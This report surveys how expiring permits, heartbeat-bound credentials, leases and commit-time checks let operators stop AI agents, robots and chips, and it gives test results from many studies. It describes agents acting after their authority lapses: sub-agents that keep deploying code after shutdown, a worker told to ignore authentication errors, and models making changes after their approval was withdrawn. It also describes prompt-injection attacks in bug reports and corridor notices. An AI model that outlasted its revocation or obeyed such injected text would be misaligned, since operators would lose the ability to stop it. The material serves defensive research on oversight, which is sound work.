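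A Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) radio needs both a grant for a channel and a separate approval to transmit. In the test sequence in Google Cloud's *Validate CBSD interoperability with SAS*, the radio obtains the grant, sends a heartbeat request, and starts transmitting only after the system approves the request. Each approval has a transmit expiry time, so the radio has to keep renewing the approval. The grant has its own expiry time. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016), the industry specification for these exchanges, also includes a procedure for giving up a grant early.

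According to Nokia, which makes a CBRS router, the radio must stop transmitting within 60 seconds of its transmit timer expiring if no heartbeat response has arrived. The cart stopped slightly before its permit ended, so its safety margin reduced the time it could use. In CBRS the margin comes after the timer expires, so the central system must wait another 60 seconds before treating the channel as clear.

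The federal rules in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) give the system 300 seconds after the sensors report a radar to confirm that each affected radio has suspended operation or moved to a free frequency. The radio starts every exchange, so the system normally sends its refusal in reply to the next heartbeat. If heartbeats come every 60 seconds, a radio with a working link stops within about 120 seconds, because the next heartbeat may be up to 60 seconds away and the radio may take up to 60 more to stop.

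If the link is down, the system has to rely on the transmit time expiring. Of the 300 seconds allowed, 60 are for stopping, so the system must never let a radio near such a radar have more than 240 seconds of transmit time left, minus a little for its own processing. On channels where no radar needs protection at such short notice, some radios now receive six hours of transmit time.

Short renewal intervals increase the load on the issuer. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examined how heartbeats time out as more radios share one system, at capacities of 40 and 60 requests a second. If each radio sends one heartbeat a minute, 40 requests a second can support at most 2,400 radios, and 60 can support 3,600. Beyond that, radios start to lose their permits even though nobody decided to withdraw them. A later section covers renewals that fail across a whole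 system.

CBRS also shows that a permit can't enforce itself. The radio runs its own timer and switches off its own transmitter. The scheme works because the radio's software enforces the timer and the owner can't simply override it. An AI agent that could edit the program holding its permit might be able to keep operating after the permit expired.

### Licenses for AI chips

Some researchers want to build a permit into the chips that run AI models. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND describe "offline licensing", under which a chip works only while it holds a valid license. They intended it for export control, reasoning that the United States could sell powerful chips to more countries if it could decline to renew the licenses of chips that smugglers diverted.

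James Petrie (2024) proposed a license check that a manufacturer could add to an AI chip by updating its firmware (built-in software). The chip would disable itself if it didn't have an up-to-date license from a regulator. For this to work, the chip must refuse firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, refuse to return to an older version, and have protected memory that keeps its data when the power is off. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already meets all three requirements. Petrie accepts that someone with the chip in a laboratory could defeat the check, but argues that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be expensive.

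The timing rule for the cart depends on the holder being honest. A chip's owner may try to cheat, and the owner controls the chip's power and possibly its clock. A license can avoid relying on the clock by allowing a fixed amount of computation, which the chip counts itself. The protected memory must record which licenses the chip has used up, or the owner could load the same one again, much as a paused program presents an old number.

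Such a license would have a long residual window. If it allowed 30 days of work at full speed, a regulator who decided to stop a chip might wait 30 days, or 60 if the owner ran it at half speed. That delay is tolerable for enforcing export rules but too long for halting a model that is doing something dangerous. A shorter license would reduce the delay, but a failure of the regulator's computers could then soon shut down compliant data centers. When the chips stopped, any machine controlled by a model running on them would lose its controller without warning, so it would still need its own safe state.

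Nvidia objects to the whole idea. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip gives hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

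The objection is strongest against a remote off switch, because a thief who stole its secret key could turn chips off at will. With renewable licenses, a stolen signing key would only let the thief keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block renewals for longer than the remaining term, which gives the owner time to respond. But firmware that can disable a chip may contain errors that let an attacker disable the chip some other way, and Reber's argument still applies to those errors.

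The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. It would also have officials study whether to add other mechanisms. A location check could reveal that a smuggler had moved a chip, but it would not stop the chip from working, as the lapse of a renewable license would.

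## Short-lived credentials for software agents

A software agent needs permission to use other people's systems, such as databases, code repositories and payment services. It carries that permission in a credential, a small file that a service checks before acting on a request. Most credentials expire, so they work like the renewable permits described above, but the service that checks a credential may have no contact with whoever issued it or with the agent that passed it on.

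### Tokens, certificates and sub-agents

An access token contains a list of permissions and an expiry time, with the issuer's digital signature over both. The agent sends the token with each request. The service verifies the signature, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and accepts or refuses the request. A thief can use an ordinary token until it expires. A certificate links the agent's identity to a public key, and the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief can't use a copied certificate without that key.

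Deochake gives typical lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates and 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting software limited access. Certificates in SPIFFE, a system for identifying programs in data centers, typically last an hour.

Many agents also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A 15-minute access token offers little protection if the refresh token lasts for months. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that a refresh token must not outlast the user's authorization.

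An agent often starts sub-agents to share its work and obtains a token for each, for example through the procedure in IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A service that receives a sub-agent's token checks its signature and whether it has expired, but not whether the parent agent is still running. In an example from Deochake, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens and then begins to write patches with security flaws. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

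Stopping the sub-agents directly is not always reliable either. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, and that a process can keep running after the agent reports that the process has stopped. The stop command had acted on a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself.

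### Heartbeat-bound credentials, step by step

Deochake's design makes a sub-agent's credential work only while its parent keeps sending signed heartbeats.

1. **Key derivation.** The parent calculates a private key for each sub-agent from its own secret key and the sub-agent's name. It keeps a separate pair of keys for heartbeats. Each sub-agent's credential includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key and the sub-agent's name, which ties the sub-agent to that parent.
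2. **Signed heartbeat.** The system divides time into numbered intervals of, say, 10 seconds. In each interval, the parent signs a message containing a hash of the interval's number and sends it to all its sub-agents.
3. **The sub-agent's proof.** A service sends the sub-agent a random number. The sub-agent signs it together with the latest heartbeat and returns the result with its credential.
4. **The freshness check.** The service compares the heartbeat's interval number with the current one on its own clock, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. It then checks the parent's signature, the hash and the sub-agent's signature.

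The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key, so the check works even if the service can't reach the parent. The operator can stop all the sub-agents by stopping the parent, because their last heartbeat soon expires.

Stopping a single sub-agent is harder. Deochake proposes that the parent leave it out when sending heartbeats. But every sub-agent of the same parent receives an identical heartbeat, so a sibling could forward its copy to the excluded sub-agent. One of the design's delivery methods relies on sub-agents forwarding heartbeats to each other. To prevent this, a service would need its own list of excluded sub-agents, or the parent would have to sign a separate heartbeat for each sub-agent.

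### The 40-second bound

The residual window, W, is at most

W = freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a freshness window of 30 seconds and a heartbeat every 10 seconds, sub-agents can keep working for at most 40 seconds after the operator stops the parent, plus any difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00. The service accepts it during that 10-second interval and the next three, until 12:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 12:00:01, the sub-agents can keep working for 39 seconds. If the operator stops it at 12:00:09, just before the next heartbeat, they have 31 seconds. A one-hour token issued just before the shutdown would last 3,600 seconds, or 90 times the 40-second worst case.

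As with permits, a slow clock extends the window. Deochake measured a window of 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow. The service refuses every sub-agent if its clock is far enough ahead. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids comparing clocks by using the warehouse cart's rule, under which each computer times its own lease from when it sent its request.

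### What the tests found

In Deochake's tests, the longest window was 39.2 seconds with a 10-second interval and 7.8 seconds with a 2-second interval, where the limit was 8 seconds. One test with three levels of agents slightly exceeded that limit, at 8.16 seconds, but the excess may only reflect how often the test made a request.

Another test used five workers running the small model GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake killed the parent, the workers with OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test lasted, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

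Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats shortened the time the workers were active but didn't slow them down. At that rate, five workers could make about 14,000 calls in an hour and about 160 in a 40-second window, which could still delete a lot of files.

The largest hierarchy had 49 agents in four levels: one at the top, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When Deochake killed the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. The lower levels took no longer than the upper ones. This matters because a coordinator can keep running after the top agent stops, and could go on sending heartbeats to its workers. The service therefore has to check the whole chain, which takes more work per request in a deeper hierarchy.

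Deochake also told a worker to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. When only guardrails (filters on the model's inputs and outputs) protected the system, the worker made 20 tool calls after losing its authority. With heartbeat-bound credentials, the service refused all ten calls the worker attempted. This result excludes any calls made before the last heartbeat expired.

The extra checks added 0.71 percent to the time the agents took to complete five typical tasks. The model's small size does little to weaken these results, because the model plays no part in the freshness check. A bigger limitation is that Deochake ran the tests on one Apple computer, with simulated network delays and losses. Nobody has yet shown how reliably heartbeats would reach thousands of agents in several regions.

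### What a stolen signing key allows

An attacker who steals the parent's private heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator stops the parent. An offline service cannot distinguish these heartbeats from real ones. To end the attack, the operator has to send every service a message withdrawing the key, which requires a working network, so in this case heartbeat-bound credentials are no better than ordinary revocation.

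Deochake proposes keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that signs messages without revealing the key. An attacker who controls the parent's software might still be able to request signatures from the enclave but, unlike someone with a stolen copy of the key, loses that access when the operator cuts the machine's power.

A stolen sub-agent key is much less useful because the thief also needs fresh heartbeats. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real sub-agent both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

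The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance so that its sub-agents can keep working through a planned disconnection. Sending the next three in advance raises the worst case from 40 seconds to 70. The service must refuse heartbeats dated in the future, or a sub-agent could use them all at once. Deochake reports that the test software did refuse them, but the published algorithm omits this check, so anyone implementing it has to add the check.

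### Lifetimes that cannot exceed the parent's

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a central gate that tracks the whole chain of delegation. Each time one agent delegates to another, two rules apply:

- **Permissions:** Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. The sub-agent's set of permissions, Kᵢ₊₁, can contain only permissions that its parent has.
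- **Lifetimes:** τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ. Each permission can last no longer for the sub-agent than for its parent.

The rule on lifetimes compares durations rather than end times, so a sub-agent's permission can outlast its parent's. Suppose a parent receives a 60-minute permission at 12:00 and passes on a 60-minute permission at 12:50. The sub-agent's permission would end at 13:50, although the parent's ends at 13:00. On every request, Tallam's gate also removes expired permissions from each agent in the chain and allows only what they all still have, so the sub-agent loses access at 13:00.

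This still doesn't connect the sub-agent to its parent's shutdown. If the operator stops the parent at 12:51 and does nothing else, the sub-agent can keep working for another nine minutes. A heartbeat-bound credential would end within 40 seconds.

Tallam also forbids permissions without an end date. A long job must renew its permission repeatedly, and the audit log records each renewal. In tests of the decision software, the rule on permissions held in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the whole architecture with live agents.

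### Leases priced by risk

An agent that can only read a file is usually less dangerous than one that can change it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, therefore propose shorter leases for more powerful permissions. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access, which gives limits of 60, 20 and just under 7 minutes.

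The agent also spends a budget for as long as it holds extra permissions. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

where w is a permission's weight and h is a surcharge that grows with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the example that Parkinson and colleagues use, an agent may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. Having one of the three gives s = 1.5 and having two gives s = 3. The system refuses the third, whatever the agent's budget.

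Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input, and has to repair some public software. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in the outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads first, writes for six minutes and then gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units, including surcharges. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240.

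In a second example, a malicious bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent starts with a budget of 600 units and receives 5 more each minute. It obtains read access to eight private repositories before it has too few units for a ninth. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all eight permissions, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended.

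But the agent has held each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes by then, which is long enough to copy the code. The ban on the third property prevents the leak because it stops the agent from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. Where nobody can undo the damage, they recommend a ban or separate approval for each use.

These figures come from a short simulation with settings the team chose to illustrate the idea. Whether real models would give up permissions to save budget is an open question. Existing credentials also may not match the lease lengths. GitHub's tokens for apps expire after an hour, so a 20-minute lease needs either early revocation or a separate program that holds the token and blocks the agent after 20 minutes.

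### Work that no longer needs the agent

A task can continue without any agent presenting a credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an operator cancels a task, the task's controller confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token and the agent's process exits. But the agent had already placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider, so a worker elsewhere can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

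The worker may also be doing a job for somebody else, so shutting it down would stop legitimate work. Zhu and Wang's solution is to withdraw the authority that came from one source, called a root, and leave other authority in place. The process has four steps:

1. **Cut.** The system permanently raises the root's version number, and the issuer stops granting authority under the old one.
2. **Fence.** Each service installs a check at the point where it accepts actions, and from then on refuses any that depend on the old version.
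3. **Account.** Each service reports every queued message, scheduled job and delegated credential that came from the old version. It either closes the item or links it to another valid source of authority. Work that a service accepted before its fence may still finish, a problem for the next section.
4. **Combine.** The coordinator matches messages sent by one service with those received by another, in case something is still in transit.

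The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't respond, the result is indeterminate, however long the coordinator waits, because a missing response doesn't show that the service's queue is empty. A timeout can still end a permit safely, because the gate rejects requests that arrive after it.

In the team's prototype, all 17 tests gave the expected result. Without a fence, neither cancelling the task nor making the cut stopped a scheduled action. The cut and fence together blocked it, even after a restart. The tests used no real outside providers, where the design would be hardest to apply. A provider that offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check its records can't give the evidence needed for a "quiescent" result. Zhu and Wang consider heartbeat-bound credentials useful in such a system but unable to close work already in a queue.

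### Signed missions for robots

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) extends expiring credentials to robots controlled by language models. The operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits such as maximum speed, and an expiry time. The model proposes actions but can't change the mission. Each action must pass two separate gates before the robot moves. One compares the action with the mission, and the other checks that it is physically safe.

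For example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. A notice in the corridor directs deliveries to Station 103, and the model changes its plan. The new route is safe, so a gate that checks only safety would allow it. The mission gate blocks it because the destination in the signed mission is still Station 101. If the change is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission.

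The gate blocks ordinary actions after any error, including an expired mission, an invalid signature, outdated sensor data or a crash in its own checking software. This could leave the robot in a corridor with its medicine at 14:30. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose a small set of emergency actions authorized in advance. The robot could stop, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. A separate policy would allow each action only in specified conditions, so a model couldn't use an "emergency" to move the robot freely.

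Those conditions are easy to get wrong. In an early test, the mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the written policy left out that condition. The gate enforced the policy as written and let the robot return. After the team added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

The main tests measured whether false instructions in text, camera images and speech transcripts could divert two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. Claude proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 proposals. It also blocked 11 attacks that the team wrote by hand and allowed seven legitimate actions.

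The results are good evidence that the gate doesn't depend on the model's resistance to manipulation. They provide less evidence about expiry, because almost all the attacks were designed to change what the robot did, not to extend its mission. The team has not yet connected the gate to a robot or a physics simulator, so nobody has measured how a robot behaves when its mission expires partway through a movement.

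### Is a shorter lifetime safer?

The case for short credential lifetimes is strongest when tasks are brief. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, considers 100 agents that each finish a task in two minutes but hold a 15-minute token, which stays valid for 13 minutes after the task ends. Over 1,000 rounds a day, Artis calculates 21,666 hours of unnecessary exposure. A day has room for only 720 consecutive two-minute rounds, which would reduce the total to 15,600 hours, still a large amount.

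Artis recommends a default token lifetime of five minutes. For longer tasks, an agent can renew its token up to a fixed number of times, but never with wider permissions.

As with the cart's permit, a shorter token lifetime means more renewals and less time to recover from a failed one. The table applies to agents that renew halfway through each token's life and keep trying if the renewal fails. Its figures for tool calls use the rate from Deochake's test of five workers.

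| Token lifetime | Calls by five workers if the parent stops just after a renewal | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents | Outage that can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14,000 | 0.6 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3,500 | 2.2 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1,200 | 6.7 | 2.5 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 160 | 50 | 20 seconds |

Each refresh can also delay the agent's work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens as a simple form of revocation, but describes them as practical only if agents can complete their transactions quickly.

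Heartbeats reduce the issuer's load because one signature serves all of a parent's sub-agents. Sending a 168-byte heartbeat to 1,000 sub-agents every 10 seconds takes about 17 kilobytes a second. However, lost heartbeats can cause false denials, in which a service refuses a legitimate sub-agent. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals with 10 percent of heartbeats lost. Services wrongly refused 1.11 percent of requests with a 10-second freshness window and 0.15 percent with a 30-second window.

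The benefit of the longer window is probably greater than those figures suggest. A sub-agent with a 30-second window has to miss four heartbeats in a row, which should happen only 0.01 percent of the time. Most of the remaining denials probably came from sub-agents that lost their first heartbeat and had no older one to use. The simulation recorded false denials even at 1 percent loss, when no sub-agent lost two heartbeats in a row. Sending the first heartbeat with the credential would avoid this problem.

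The simulation assumed that messages were lost independently. As with watchdogs, bursts of losses are much worse, and a 40-second break stops every sub-agent at once. The results also depended on how widely sub-agents forwarded each heartbeat. When they forwarded it to three others, the parent could not reach about 11 percent of them, and services refused almost 11 percent of requests however few messages were lost. Forwarding to five others reduced this to zero.

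A shorter lifetime also helps only once somebody decides to stop the agent. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, replacing five-minute tokens with a 40-second window reduces the total exposure from 15 minutes to 10 minutes and 40 seconds. Faster detection would then help more than a further cut in the lifetime.

Sometimes a permission should end before it expires because the agent or its task has changed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent with permission to investigate a failed test. While the permission is still valid, the agent might save a malicious instruction to its memory, add a tool that uses the network, or start deploying code. They propose that each permission list the changes after which it remains valid, and that a monitor outside the agent suspend it after any other change. They include a mathematical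 proof but no experiment.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers restricting a sub-agent when its parent agent's security has deteriorated, even if the sub-agent's own credential is still valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other events that should trigger revocation, including a finished task, a new prompt or model, corrupted memory and unusual patterns of requests.

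For a task that takes two minutes, a sensible starting point is a five-minute token that is revoked when the task finishes. An agent that can delete data or move money needs a shorter-lived token and a separate check on each irreversible action, since even 40 seconds is long enough to carry one out. An agent that only reads public documents can have a one-hour token, because the disruption from interrupting it would usually outweigh the value of its access to an attacker.

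## Stopping work already in progress

An expiry time blocks new actions but doesn't halt or undo those that a service has already accepted. Suppose an agent's payment token expires at noon. At 11:59:59 the agent asks to charge a customer's card, and the payment service checks the token, finds it valid and queues the charge. The service doesn't check the token again before it captures the payment (takes the money) at 12:00:02, two seconds after the agent's authority ended.

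A shorter credential lifetime doesn't close this gap, because the three seconds between check and capture don't depend on the lifetime. The residual window must also include the time accepted work takes to finish. If an agent's credential can last another 40 seconds, and the agent can use it to start a ten-minute job, the last effect may come 10 minutes and 40 seconds after an operator decides to stop the agent.

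### Four meanings of "stop"

An agent framework is the software that runs a model's tool calls. Most frameworks let an operator require approval for an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks against what an operator would expect of them:

- **Approval.** While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its sensitive actions takes effect.
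- **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **Resumption.** When the run continues after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the framework has reported the stop, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect once the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. The tests used small programs with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework.

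| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after the run resumes | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
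| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes first, then the timeout appears |

Khan ranks the parallel action as the most serious failure. A model can request several tool calls at once, and the framework runs them in parallel. If one call needs approval, the framework pauses only that call's branch. For example, an agent might request a refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The email goes out while the supervisor is still reading the request, and rejecting the refund can't recall the email.

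Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find the limits of this fault. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. An approval request placed directly before an action therefore blocks that action, but not other actions in the same step as the request.

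LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, so it repeats any actions the step took before the pause. If the step charged a card before asking for approval, it charges the card again when the run resumes. Three other frameworks avoid this by storing the results of completed work.

Actions still take effect after a cancellation when a tool runs on a separate thread, because the thread keeps running after the main program stops waiting for it. In three of the Python frameworks, tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even tools written this way finished their work, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them.

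Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so a program can recover from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions, but parallel actions still ran during a pause. A cancelled step also finished its work unless it was sending heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to heartbeats.

### How often live models trigger the fault

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. A sensitive action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 percent: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The counts differed only because some models requested calls together more often than others, and the action went ahead every time they did. A separate test with pauses of up to two seconds gave the same result at every length, because the action finished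 before the framework gave anyone a chance to reject it.

The 18 percent comes from three tasks Khan chose that tend to produce parallel calls, in a test workflow that placed the sensitive action alongside the approval request instead of after it, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan didn't design, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of the 52 batches that contained a sensitive action. On five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

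These models are no longer the newest, but the fault is in the frameworks, so any model that requests such calls together will trigger it. Later versions of the frameworks may behave differently. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a cancelled LlamaIndex task that ran to completion. None of them describes an action that went ahead while someone was still deciding whether to allow it, although an operator might never notice if that happened.

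### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each action has to pass before it takes effect. The tool sends SoundGate the name of the run and a fixed name for the action, such as "refund order 512", and acts only if it receives a release. SoundGate makes its checks in this order:

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
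3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The first check works much like a numbered permit. A thread that outlives its run can still request an action, but the request carries the cancelled run's name, so the check rejects it. The second check blocks duplicates only if the framework reuses an action's name when it repeats the action, rather than generating a new name for each attempt.

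With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested whether SoundGate obstructs legitimate work, using 20 customer-service conversations in which every change was approved immediately. It released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. The conversations lasted more than half a minute, so the delay is negligible for work of this kind, but 20 changes are too few to rule out occasional refusals.

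If SoundGate crashes or the tool can't reach it, the tool must not act. A held action would also wait indefinitely if nobody approved or rejected it, so Khan uses a timer that rejects it after a set period. SoundGate then blocks any late approval.

All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every tool acts only through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it can act without SoundGate's approval. Khan therefore tested a stricter setup in which the operating system lets a tool's process open network connections only to SoundGate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, and the developer finds the mistake. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

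### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it. The noon payment went wrong in a similar way, because the check came three seconds before the money moved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes that the service check authority and make the change in one indivisible operation, so that nobody can withdraw an approval between the two. The payment service would then check the token again at 12:00:02, when it tried to capture the payment, and refuse.

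Besides the expiry time, the check has to confirm that the approval is live and names this exact action, that the facts behind it have not changed, that any earlier steps are complete, and that nobody has cancelled the branch of work that leads to the action. All of this evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. If software checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches version 8, the first approval passes one check and the withdrawn approval passes the other, although no live approval covers version 8.

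Such mistakes occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, somebody could rewrite a script after a person had approved running it.

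A designer could instead rely on the model to check its own authority. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorized change when the service did not check.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change | Could look up the status |
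|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.)

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked up the status on its own. The first column is a harsh test because in many of those runs the model had no way to discover the change. An operator who withdraws an approval can't rely on a notice arriving in time either, so the service needs its own check. In the same tasks, services that checked when committing a change made no unauthorized changes.

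Refusals also worked better when the agent had a permitted alternative. In a test with coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published all 12 fixes to a live system after someone had silently withdrawn permission. When the service instead checked permission at commitment, it refused all 12. In 11 of those cases, the agent then published to a test system, the fallback named in its instructions.

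One indivisible check is harder to arrange when one service records approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation that the second service can use once, for one exact action, within a short time. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock can be wrong by ε, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the first service issues the reservation. For a five-second reservation and clocks within 0.1 seconds of the true time, that is 5.2 seconds. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so the action can still happen until the reservation expires. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

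### What a safe state is for software

A card payment usually begins with an authorization, in which the bank sets the money aside. If the payment service then refuses the noon payment at capture, the customer can't use that money until the merchant cancels the authorization or it lapses.

A program that halts partway through a task can leave things in a much worse state than a robot arm that halts partway through a movement, which usually just holds its position. If the program halts during a $500 transfer, it may have taken the money from one account without adding it to the other. The accounts are correct before the transfer and after it is complete, but $500 is missing in between. Similarly, an agent that halts while replacing a server's firewall rules may have deleted the old rules without writing the new ones, leaving the server open to anyone.

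A safe state for software therefore takes three steps to reach:

- **Refuse new writes.** The gate rejects any new change from the stopped agent.
- **Finish or cancel open transactions.** A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all. If both accounts are in one database, it can cancel a half-finished transfer by itself.
- **Compensate for partial changes.** If the accounts are at two banks, no single database can cancel the transfer. Some other action has to reverse the first half, such as paying the money back.

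Whether to finish or cancel depends on why the agent stopped. If its permit lapsed because of a network fault partway through a transfer that everyone wanted, finishing is usually better. If an operator stopped the agent because it was sending money to the wrong person, the transfer should not go through.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether they can be undone. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee, but holds the email until the rest has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it discards the email and cancels the bookings that went through, starting with those that depend on others. *Cordon* (2026) describes a stricter version that holds every outside effect until the whole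 task has passed its checks.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks while making 30 percent of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 57 percent of the tasks without leaving behind unwanted effects such as duplicate orders, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most alternatives. Restoring a saved checkpoint did almost as well, at 53 percent, but doing so can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. Both results depend on a developer labeling each tool correctly. Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, are little help with labeling. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways outside effects can go wrong and finds that the protocol's standard labels don't fully express any of the tool properties that would prevent them.

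Compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a new action, which needs its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence. An error message also doesn't prove that the original action failed, because the service may have acted before its reply was lost. Software that refunds a charge without checking that it went through may return money it never took. Some systems ask a language model to work out how to undo each step, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model can get this wrong.

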